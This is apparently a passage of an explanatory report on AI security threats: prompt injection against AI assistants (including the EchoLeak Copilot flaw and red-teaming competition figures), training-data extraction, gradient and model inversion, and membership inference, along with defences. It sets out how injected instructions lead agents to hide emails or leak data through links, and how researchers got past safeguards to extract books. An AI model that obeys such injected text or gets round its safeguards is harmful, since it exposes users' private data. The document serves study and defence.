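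Some large publishers have adopted signing. NVIDIA reports that it signs each model version in the OpenSSF format, and IBM has published instructions for checking signatures on its Granite models. HiddenLayer, a security company that employs one of the announcement's authors, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle repository are adopting the format. Nobody seems to have published the overall share of models that are signed or, more importantly, the share of downloads that users verify.

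### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, organisations can search their inventories for the systems that contain it. In May, agencies from the G7 countries published guidance by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) on what such an inventory should contain for AI. The guidance groups the entries under seven headings: the inventory itself, the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance measures. The entries for a model include its producer, its version, a hash of its files, how it was trained and which earlier model it was built from.

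The guidance is voluntary. In separate advice, the US National Security Agency and its partners tell organisations to require an AI bill of materials from their suppliers, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. Adoption figures do not seem to be available.

The supplier or whoever else compiles the inventory can omit entries or get them wrong. A signature on the inventory shows who compiled it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the entries are correct. Even an accurate inventory would list the poisoned scans as an ordinary dataset until someone discovered the tampering.

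## Instructions hidden in the data a model reads

A model with clean training data, a valid signature and unaltered parameters can still act against its user because of something it reads. Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI assistant to summarise her morning's email, and a gardening club's newsletter in her inbox includes a line asking any AI that reads it to put the club's plant sale at the top of its summary. If the assistant complies, the manager reads about the plant sale before she reads about a broken scanner, and she has no reason to suspect that someone else chose the order.

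The newsletter's author has given the assistant an instruction without having an account with it or access to the hospital's computers. This is indirect prompt injection, the same attack as hiding instructions in a patient's referral letter.

### One stream of tokens

Before the model answers, the software around it joins together the developer's instructions $s$, the manager's request $u$ and the emails $d$. The model receives them as a single sequence of tokens and generates its answer $y$ from the probabilities

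$$p_\theta(y\mid s,u,d)$$

Markers usually show where each part of the input begins, but they are tokens too. The model has learned from examples how to treat the text that follows each marker. Nothing in its computation prevents it from treating a sentence in an email as a request.

Databases once had a similar problem. If a website builds database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types, the visitor can type a command and the database will run it. Programmers solved this by sending the database a command with blanks and supplying the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before it handles the text, so it treats the text only as a value.

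A language model has no such blanks. It also can't ignore the emails, because the summary has to depend on them. The developer wants $d$ to affect the summary's content but not which task the assistant performs, and the model has to infer that difference from the meaning of the text each time.

Unlike data poisoning, which changes the parameters $\theta$, prompt injection changes only the data $d$. The injection therefore stops having an effect when the newsletter leaves the mailbox, unless the assistant has saved the instruction in a memory or passed it on. An investigator who has kept a log of what the model read can find the injected instruction there. The term "poisoning" can be confusing because researchers also use it for planting false documents in a collection that a model searches. That attack doesn't change the parameters, and a single document can be enough.

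### False answers, unauthorised actions and leaks

The plant sale is a trivial case of a falsified answer. Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations in which injected text led models to summarise sources wrongly, repeat the attacker's information or leave out certain sources. A company bidding for a hospital contract could use the same method to keep a rival's lower bid out of a summary.

If the assistant can also manage the mailbox, the attacker can trigger actions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario from a public competition in which a user asks for any urgent emails. A marketing message contains instructions for the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. When the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. An injected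 message could also spread from mailbox to mailbox, like a computer worm, by making the assistant send copies to everyone in the address book.

An assistant can leak private data only if it has access to the data and a way to send it out. Forwarding an email is the obvious way, but a web link also works. The injected text can include an instruction to put private information into a web address on the attacker's server, which records the information when the user's software requests that address.

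### EchoLeak

A flaw of this kind affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. Microsoft published the flaw, better known as EchoLeak, in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June 2025. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces the entry, in which Microsoft describes the flaw as a way for an unauthorised attacker to obtain information over a network by injecting commands into Copilot.

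Positive Technologies' *Microsoft · M365 Copilot · CVE-2025-32711* describes how the attack worked. The attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. The employee didn't have to open it. When they later asked Copilot a routine question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material, followed the instructions and collected internal data. It then placed the data in a link to the attacker's server.

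Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reports that Microsoft scored the severity of the Copilot flaw at 9.3 out of 10. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a second score of 7.5. Both scores are based on a high loss of confidentiality and an attack that requires no account and no action by the victim. The higher score also includes some damage to integrity and effects on systems beyond Copilot.

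Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could fix the flaw without customers having to do anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) found no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

### How often hijacking succeeds

NIST uses the term agent hijacking for attacks in which injected instructions make an agent carry out the attacker's task. In January 2025, CAISI, NIST's centre for AI testing, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which measured hijacking on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used AgentDojo, ETH Zurich's set of simulated workplaces with tools such as email and banking. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across data containing instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes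 the malicious task.

The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and measured them on tasks they had set aside, to avoid fitting the attacks to the test. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three other simulated settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the user's environment.

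Models vary their answers, so an attacker who fails once may succeed by repeating the same attack. CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25. If $p_j$ is the chance of success on task $j$ and attempts are independent, the average over $m$ tasks after $k$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(1-(1-p_j)^k\Big)$$

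If every task had a 57% chance of success per attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. An average of 80% would fit tasks with widely different success rates. For example, hypothetical rates of 90%, 90%, 90%, 15% and 0% average 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25. The tasks also differ in harm, but an innocuous email to a stranger counts as much towards the average as running a malicious program, so CAISI recommends reporting each task separately.

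Dziemian and colleagues collected far more attacks through a competition in late 2025, in which the security company Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes for attacks on 13 leading models. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing it in the final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against each model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

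These figures are lower because attackers also had to hide the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply passed the test for concealment in only about half of those cases. The competition otherwise favoured attackers, who could see the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. The bound holds for attackers of similar skill, but many participants were inexperienced, and more skilled attackers could exceed it.

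Attacks that beat the most robust model, Opus 4.5, also worked most widely on other models. The researchers kept 44 of these attacks, which succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks they kept from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a robust model with attacks copied from weaker ones will therefore learn very little. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that robustness didn't consistently follow general ability, so buyers can't infer one from the other.

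Gray Swan has continued to run the competition, most recently in August 2026. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has since opened a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in the form customers use.

Developers' own reports give more recent figures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers a Gray Swan test that used only very strong attacks. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and The Decoder compares Opus 5, from July, with its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

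| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five malicious tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, with safeguards | – | 57.1% after 200 | VentureBeat |
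| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's indirect-injection test | – | 5.5% after 15 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, the same test | – | 2.0% after 15 | The Decoder |

Only the last two rows allow a fair comparison between models, because the other tests used different attacks and tasks. Even for one model, the results depend heavily on the setting. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, without added safeguards. Against Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts succeeded in the open competition and 4.7% in the test with stronger attacks.

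Newer models have continued to improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes it as the company's most robust model yet on the indirect-injection test. Comparing companies is harder. VentureBeat surveyed their safety documents earlier in the year and found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks, and that Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.

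Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. But attackers don't choose their attacks at random. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that a test of Anthropic's coding agent measured an attack success rate of 0.00%, but a researcher's targeted attack then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries.

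### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers can train a model to give their instructions priority over the user's, and to treat text from emails or web pages only as information. Some training examples include documents with instructions in them, and the model gets a higher score when it continues with the user's task. This training makes the model less likely to obey those instructions but doesn't prevent it, because the model still reads everything in one sequence and may misjudge a passage unlike anything in its training.

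OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol suggest that instructions hidden in data are harder to resist than direct ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions but 97.13% of those hidden in outside content. The failure rate was nearly 300 times as high for hidden attempts, though the two sets of attacks may not have been equally difficult.

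It is hard to measure how many tasks a model fails because of such training, since that would require a copy of the same model trained without it. Some failures are predictable. If the manager asks the assistant to do whatever the finance director's email requests, a model that never acts on instructions in an email won't do what she asked.

### Filtering what the model reads

A filter is a separate program, often another language model, that checks incoming text for instructions and blocks or removes what it finds. Some filters check the agent's proposed actions instead. An operator can add a filter without retraining the main model. However, filters also make mistakes, and text that deceives the main model may deceive the filter too.

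AgentDojo tested a filter on an agent built on GPT-4o in 2024. The filter cut the success rate of attacks from about 58% to 8%. But it often mistook harmless data for an attack, so the agent completed only about 41% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 69% without the filter. Newer filters may interfere less with ordinary tasks. Attackers still got past the safeguards on Opus 4.6 in 57.1% of cases after 200 attempts, and neither filter is guaranteed to stop attacks.

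### Planning before reading

Another approach is to build the agent so that untrusted text can't choose its actions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the work between two models. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send the budget to an auditor whose address is in this morning's email.

1. The first model sees only her request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the budget there.
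2. Ordinary software runs the program. When the program needs something from the email, it asks the second model, which can read the email but has no tools.
3. The software labels the address with its origin and keeps the label attached to anything computed from it.
4. Before sending the budget, the software checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy forbids sending internal files to an address taken from an outside email, the software stops or asks the manager to confirm.

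The program depends on $s$ and $u$ but not on $d$, so no wording in an email can add a step to it. An attacker may still trick the second model into returning the wrong address, so CaMeL also needs the labels and the policy. The guarantee covers only what the policy forbids, and it fails if the manager approves every warning without reading it.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Some of the lost tasks require the agent to read something before it can know what to do next. This is a greater problem for agents that operate a screen, since each click may depend on what has just appeared. In 2026, Foerster and colleagues adapted the method to such agents by planning every possible branch in advance, and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. They also found that an attacker could change what was on the screen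 to steer the agent down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

One family of Dziemian and colleagues' universal attacks worked in 21 of 41 scenarios, and they conclude from the attacks that developers need designs of this kind as well as better training. Least privilege, an older security practice mentioned in a January notice in the Federal Register (2026), also helps. It means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. An assistant that only summarises email doesn't need to send messages or load links from outside the hospital, and without those permissions it can't leak the mailbox by either route.

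None of this protects the summary itself, because CaMeL's second model has to read the newsletter to summarise it and may still put the plant sale first.

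## Extracting memorised training data

A model can disclose text from its training data long after the developer has deleted the files, because training stored the text in its parameters. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a language model on old referral letters so that it can draft new ones. If a doctor types the opening of a letter and the model completes it with another patient's name and diagnosis, the hospital has disclosed a medical record without anyone breaking into its archive.

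A model memorises specific training examples when it stores them in a way that lets someone recover them. Recovering them from a generative model is called training-data extraction.

### What counts as memorised

The usual test, called discoverable extraction, starts from text that the tester knows was in the training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the common set-up, in which the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The model usually generates the most probable token at each step. This is a good way for a developer to audit a model, but an outsider trying to extract private text, such as a letter, rarely has the first half.

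Another definition covers only text that an attacker can recover without already knowing it. The attacker generates a large amount of text with the model and then has to work out which parts come from the training data. Carlini and colleagues used such a definition in 2021, and *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) calls it κ-eidetic memorisation, where the recovered text appears in at most κ training examples. A phone number that appears in a single document is a more worrying leak than a licence notice that appears in thousands.

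Both definitions give a yes-or-no answer, but chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore counted repeated attempts. If a passage $z$ has a known opening of $a$ tokens and a continuation of $k$ tokens, the chance of producing the continuation in one attempt is

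$$p_z=\prod_{t=a+1}^{a+k}p_\theta(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

This is usually tiny. Even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, it produces all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p_z)^n$, so reaching a probability of $p$ takes

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

If a model has a 1% chance of producing a memorised string on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 attempts is $1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%$, and reaching a 90% chance takes 230 attempts. An attacker looking for a credit card number can check each candidate elsewhere, so one success is enough. A tester can calculate these chances without making the attempts, because one pass of the string through the model gives the probability of every token.

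Hayes and colleagues applied both kinds of test to 10,000 emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose emails are in a public training dataset. With Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model, the yes-or-no test extracted 1.3% of the emails, and unlimited attempts extracted 9.04%. Always taking the most probable token can miss a memorised passage if the correct token ranks second at a single position. In one such case, random sampling would have produced the whole continuation 16.2% of the time.

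A model can also produce the right words without having memorised them, because they are predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by testing a model whose training data is public on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cut-off and 5,000 from after it. When the missing ending was ten tokens long, the model completed 7.54% of the earlier passages correctly. The false-positive rate, estimated from the later passages, which the model could not have memorised, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were not evidence of memorisation. With 50-token endings, the two figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

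They turned this comparison into a statistical test. The tester computes a score for the suspected passage $s$, such as its $p_z$, and for $N$ similar passages $W_i$ that were not in the training data:

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ \text{score}(W_i)\ge\text{score}(s)\}}{N+1}$$

If 4 of 999 comparison passages score at least as high as $s$, then $\hat p=5/1000$. A tester who claims memorisation only when $\hat p$ is 0.005 or less will be wrong about at most 0.5% of passages that were not in the training data, provided the comparison passages really are similar.

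A model can memorise text that an attacker could not realistically extract. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, an openly published model from Meta, by comparing *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. The least probable memorised passages would take longer than the age of the universe to extract. The researchers therefore propose calling text extractable only if it passes the comparison and comes out within a realistic number of attempts.

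### Why models memorise

Each repetition of a passage in the training data moves the model's parameters further towards reproducing it. Larger models have more parameters to store it in. In Hayes and colleagues' test, the yes-or-no extraction rate rose from 0.76% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 3.07% for one with 12 billion. A longer opening also raises the measured rate, by revealing more of what the model already stores. Llama 3.1 70B yielded about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when testers supplied 50 tokens at a time, and nearly 80% when they supplied 800.

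Some memorisation may be necessary for accuracy. If the hospital's training set has only one scan of a rare tumour, the model has no general pattern to learn and may recognise the next case only if it has stored the first. Training can't distinguish a useful rare case from a labelling mistake, so a procedure that learns rare cases will tend to store some mistakes too. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman developed this argument about the labels that classifiers give to rare examples, so it doesn't show that a language model has to be able to reproduce a patient's letter.

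There is also a limit to how much a model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which have no patterns to learn, so anything the models retained had to be memorised. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. When trained on ordinary text, the models memorised until they reached this capacity. With more data, they memorised particular examples less as they began to generalise.

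At the common ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter is 0.18 bits per training token. If a typical token takes about 3 bits to store, a model could hold at most 6% of its training text. But this limit does not protect any particular text. Morris and colleagues tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters. If 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for a far larger model with 70 billion parameters, its capacity is about 250 billion bits, and a novel of 100,000 tokens would need about a millionth of that.

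### From fragments to whole books

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues reported the first large extraction of training data from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-2. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), this work showed that an attacker who can only query a model can recover hundreds of training sequences word for word, including rare and sensitive ones.

Extracting training data from chatbots is harder because they are fine-tuned to answer a prompt instead of continuing it. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues still got ChatGPT to output training text. They didn't know what was in ChatGPT's training data, so they compared the output with text that OpenAI had probably used and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

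In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested whether 14 openly published models had memorised whole books. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had trained on. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and, at each step, calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 tokens of the text. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

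Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but passages it had at least a 1% probability of reproducing covered 90.89% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Coverage of the same book was 25.48% for an older Llama model of similar size. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author is among those suing Meta, was below 0.4% in every model. Researchers then had Llama 3.1 70B generate the whole of *Harry Potter* from only its first few words. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the real book, where 1 is a perfect match.

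To check for false positives, they ran the same procedure on books published after the models' training. It found no extractable text apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. In one of these novels, every passage was at least a trillion times less probable than the threshold.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards that openly published models lack. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The table shows their best-known case, the first *Harry Potter* book.

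| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the main run | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

The researchers had no access to the training data, so they had to rely on the length of matching passages as evidence of memorisation. They counted only nearly identical passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. As a control, they tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cut-offs, and the attempt failed at the first step.

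The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them. *Harry Potter* was an extreme case. Most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and attempts on one book recovered nothing from any model. Newer models have since replaced all four, and these results can't show how much the newer ones would reveal.

### A dispute over fine-tuning

Many developers let customers fine-tune a commercial model on their own data. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that this can undo the safeguards against reciting books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, including single passages of more than 460 words.

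*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) accepts the long passages as genuine but rejects the percentages. These include every match of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts for each excerpt, and a phrase such as "two cups on the table" can match by chance. Many of the matching words could also have come from the summaries. Cooper would have run the same procedure on books published after the models were trained, to see how much text it would wrongly count as memorised.

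The match lengths given in the current version of the study by Liu and colleagues support much of this criticism. When the models were fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the words counted as memorised were in matches of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. The study's controls, which compare the test books with unrelated books and with text generated for them, help to estimate chance matches, but they can't show how many words came from a book's own summary.

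Even so, GPT-4o's output contained 68.9% of the children's novel *Coraline* in matching passages of at least 50 words. Neither chance nor a summary could plausibly explain that. Readers should treat percentages of a whole book with caution unless the researchers counted only long matches, as Ahmed and colleagues did.

The most useful finding for a defender is that the fine-tuning that made Llama 3.1 405B a chatbot seems to have hidden memorised text without removing it. On the same five-word measure, coverage was 92.0% in the version Meta published before that fine-tuning and 10.5–24.5% in the version it published after. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the chatbot on novels by Haruki Murakami, coverage of other authors' books rose to 49.7–80.3%. The conclusion depends on this fall and rise rather than on the exact figures, which have the weaknesses that Cooper describes.

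### Personal details and customers' data

Memorisation is harder to verify for personal details than for novels, because personal details are short and a model can easily invent them. A model asked for an email address will nearly always produce something that looks like one. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore counts only addresses that appear in the training data. In 5,000 queries that contained no personal information, GPT-J-6B, an openly published model, produced an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails. That is a substantial leak from a small, old model, though the emails had been public for years.

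Fine-tuning data may be more sensitive than web text, because companies often fine-tune models on their own records. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that the number of times a personal detail appeared in such data was a poor predictor of whether it leaked, so even a name that appears only once may still leak.

An attacker may also be able to increase the leakage by poisoning the training data, which is usually an attack on integrity. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines a provider that collects fine-tuning records from many people, one of whom tries to make the finished model reveal the others' records. The researchers added 100 poisoned records to 5,040 ordinary ones and fine-tuned four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

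### Is extraction rare?

Developers have long maintained that extraction is a minor problem. Liu and colleagues quote comments from 2023 in which OpenAI told US copyright officials that its models do not store copies of their training data. Google made a similar statement. Companies defending copyright lawsuits also describe memorisation as a rare "bug" and point to the safeguards that a user must bypass to make a model output memorised text.

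The claim that memorisation is rare is correct on average. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and most of the 200 books in the 2025 study were barely memorised. However, an average is a poor guide to the risk for a particular author or patient, because a model that has memorised 0.6% of a collection may still contain one of the books almost in full.

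The claim about effort holds only for some systems. Recovering *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet took deliberate circumvention and cost about $120, far more than the book. Cooper estimates that Liu and colleagues' experiments cost at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced most of *Harry Potter* without circumvention, for less than $10 each.

The cost of extraction also protects novels better than secrets. People can pirate a bestseller without a chatbot, but a private phone number may be available nowhere else, and disclosing it once is enough to do harm. Popular systems also receive very many queries. If a million users happen to type the words before a memorised passage and the model completes it once in 1,000 attempts, it will disclose the passage about 1,000 times.

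The claim that models store no copies is the weakest. A model's parameters don't contain a text file, but a model that can generate nearly all of a 300-page book from its opening words must have stored the book's wording in some form. Courts disagree about the legal consequences.

### Removing duplicates

Since repetition increases memorisation, developers remove repeated text before training. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that common training datasets contained up to 19.4% exact duplicates and 13.6% near duplicates. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the two main methods. One deletes the extra copies of any string of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once. The other computes a compact fingerprint of each document, designed to be similar for similar documents, and uses the fingerprints to find and remove near duplicates.

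Deduplication works well against memorisation of repeated text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on deduplicated web text produced about a tenth as much memorised text as a model trained on the original data. Deduplication also saves computation, so developers have little reason not to do it.

Deduplication software can't find every copy. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested models trained on deduplicated data and attributed their remaining memorisation of often-repeated text to duplicates that the software had missed. Methods that can process hundreds of gigabytes have to use simple definitions of a duplicate. For example, a rule that counts only repeated passages of at least 50 tokens will miss a patient's address that appears in twenty otherwise different letters.

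Deduplication does not protect text that occurs only once, and *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) cites several studies that found memorisation with little or no duplication. Developers often train on fine-tuning data several times, which repeats every record even if the dataset has no duplicates. Protecting unique records requires a method that limits each record's influence on the model, such as differential privacy.

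### Filtering the output

An output filter compares what a model is about to return with a list of protected texts and blocks any match. Google uses one for Gemini. Liu and colleagues sometimes received an empty response with a notice identifying the book and the position of the matching text. Ahmed and colleagues encountered the same filter and still recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter*.

A filter of this kind leaves the text in the parameters, so it offers no protection once someone has a copy of the model. Its designers also have to choose how close a match it should block. If it blocks only exact copies, the model can return the same passage with a few words changed. Code is especially difficult, because renaming the variables changes the text but not what the program does. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) addresses this kind of leak, which text comparisons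 can miss.

Short personal details are hard to filter. A filter that looks for 50 matching tokens will never block a phone number, but one that blocks everything resembling a phone number will also stop a hospital's assistant from giving out its own reception desk's number. To tell private numbers from public ones, the filter needs a list of the private numbers, which is itself sensitive. A notice that a passage was blocked for matching a protected text can also suggest that the developer has a copy of that text.

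### Reconstructing scans from a classifier

A predictive model doesn't generate text or images, but an attacker can sometimes use it to reconstruct what its training data looked like. This is called model inversion. The attacker chooses a label $y$ and searches for an input that the model assigns to it with high confidence:

$$\max_x\ \log f_\theta(x)_y-\lambda R(x)$$

The term $R(x)$ penalises unrealistic images. Without it, the search often ends in meaningless noise that the model classifies confidently. As in evasion, the attacker follows the gradient or estimates it from queries. Newer attacks search only among images that a generative model can produce. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) notes that such attacks can get better results from queries alone than comparable attacks with full access.

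What the attacker learns depends on what a label represents. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes attacks that recover individual records from those that recover a typical member of a class or the general distribution of the data. In a face recogniser, each label represents one person, so a typical image for that label may be a recognisable portrait. In the hospital's classifier, the label "tumour" covers thousands of patients, and a typical image may resemble none of them. A realistic image is weak evidence of a leak in either case, because the generative model may have supplied the details. To show that a scan came from the training set, a tester has to compare it with the scans in that set.

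### Reconstructing scans from gradients

The 100 hospitals that train a model together keep their scans, but the updates they send can reveal them. Suppose one hospital computes a gradient from a single scan $x$, and the network's first layer computes $z_i=w_i\cdot x+b_i$ for each unit $i$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w_i}=\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z_i}\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial b_i}=\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z_i}$$

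Dividing the gradient for the weights by the gradient for $b_i$ gives $x$ exactly, as long as the gradient for $b_i$ is not zero. For example, if the gradient for the weights is $(0.10, 0.35)$ and the gradient for $b_i$ is 0.5, the two pixel values were 0.2 and 0.7.

With a batch of scans, each unit's gradient is an average over all of them, and the division usually gives a blend. If a unit responds to only one scan in the batch, however, the division still recovers that scan. For networks where this doesn't work, attackers can start from a random image $x'$ with a guessed label $y'$ and adjust it until its gradient matches the observed gradient $g$:

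$$\min_{x'}\ \big\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x'),y')-g\big\|_2^2$$

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how researchers have extended these attacks to large batches, to leaks that build up over several rounds, and to text.

Researchers disagree about how serious the threat is in practice. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) concludes that reconstructing images by matching gradients is unlikely to succeed against modern, well-optimised image models, even when the gradients come from a single image. But in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) calculated the images directly instead of searching for them, using an approach inspired by codes that restore lost data. They recovered 94–100% of the photographs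 in batches of up to 128, just by observing one round of training, without tampering with it.

These results concern different attacks, so both can be right. The newer attack applies when participants send the gradient of one batch. In many real systems, each participant takes several training steps before sending an update, which makes the attack's calculation harder. Until someone tests the newer attack under those conditions, a hospital would be unwise to treat its updates as anonymous.

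Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of all updates, offers some protection. But if each participant sends the gradient of one batch, the sum is equivalent to the gradient of one large batch. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred images when the attacker could also manipulate the model. Ten hospitals contributing 32 scans each would form a batch of that size, although the attacker wouldn't know which hospital each scan came from.

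## Inferring who or what was in the training data

The insurer that queried the hospital's model with an applicant's old scan was attempting membership inference. It already had the scan and only wanted to know whether the hospital had trained the model on it, because that would show that the applicant had been a patient at the cancer clinic.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that, with access only to the models' predictions, such attacks can work on models trained by commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets consisted of hospital discharge records, where simply being in the data is sensitive.

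### A guessing game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game between a trainer and a guesser:

1. The trainer draws a training set at random from a large population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The trainer tosses a coin. On heads, the trainer picks a record from the training set, and on tails a fresh record from the same population.
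3. The guesser receives the record with its correct label, and can query the model and draw other records from the population.
4. The guesser decides whether the record was in the training set.

A blind guess about whether a record was in the training data is right half the time. Records inside and outside the training data come from the same population, so the guesser can do better only by learning something from the model.

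Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the simplest strategy is to guess that an example is a "member" of the training set whenever its loss is low. Against a CIFAR-10 image classifier, this strategy was right about 60% of the time. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the guesses should be most reliable, only 48% were members. An image can have a low loss because the model trained on it or because it is easy to classify, and the loss alone doesn't show which.

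### Comparing a record with itself

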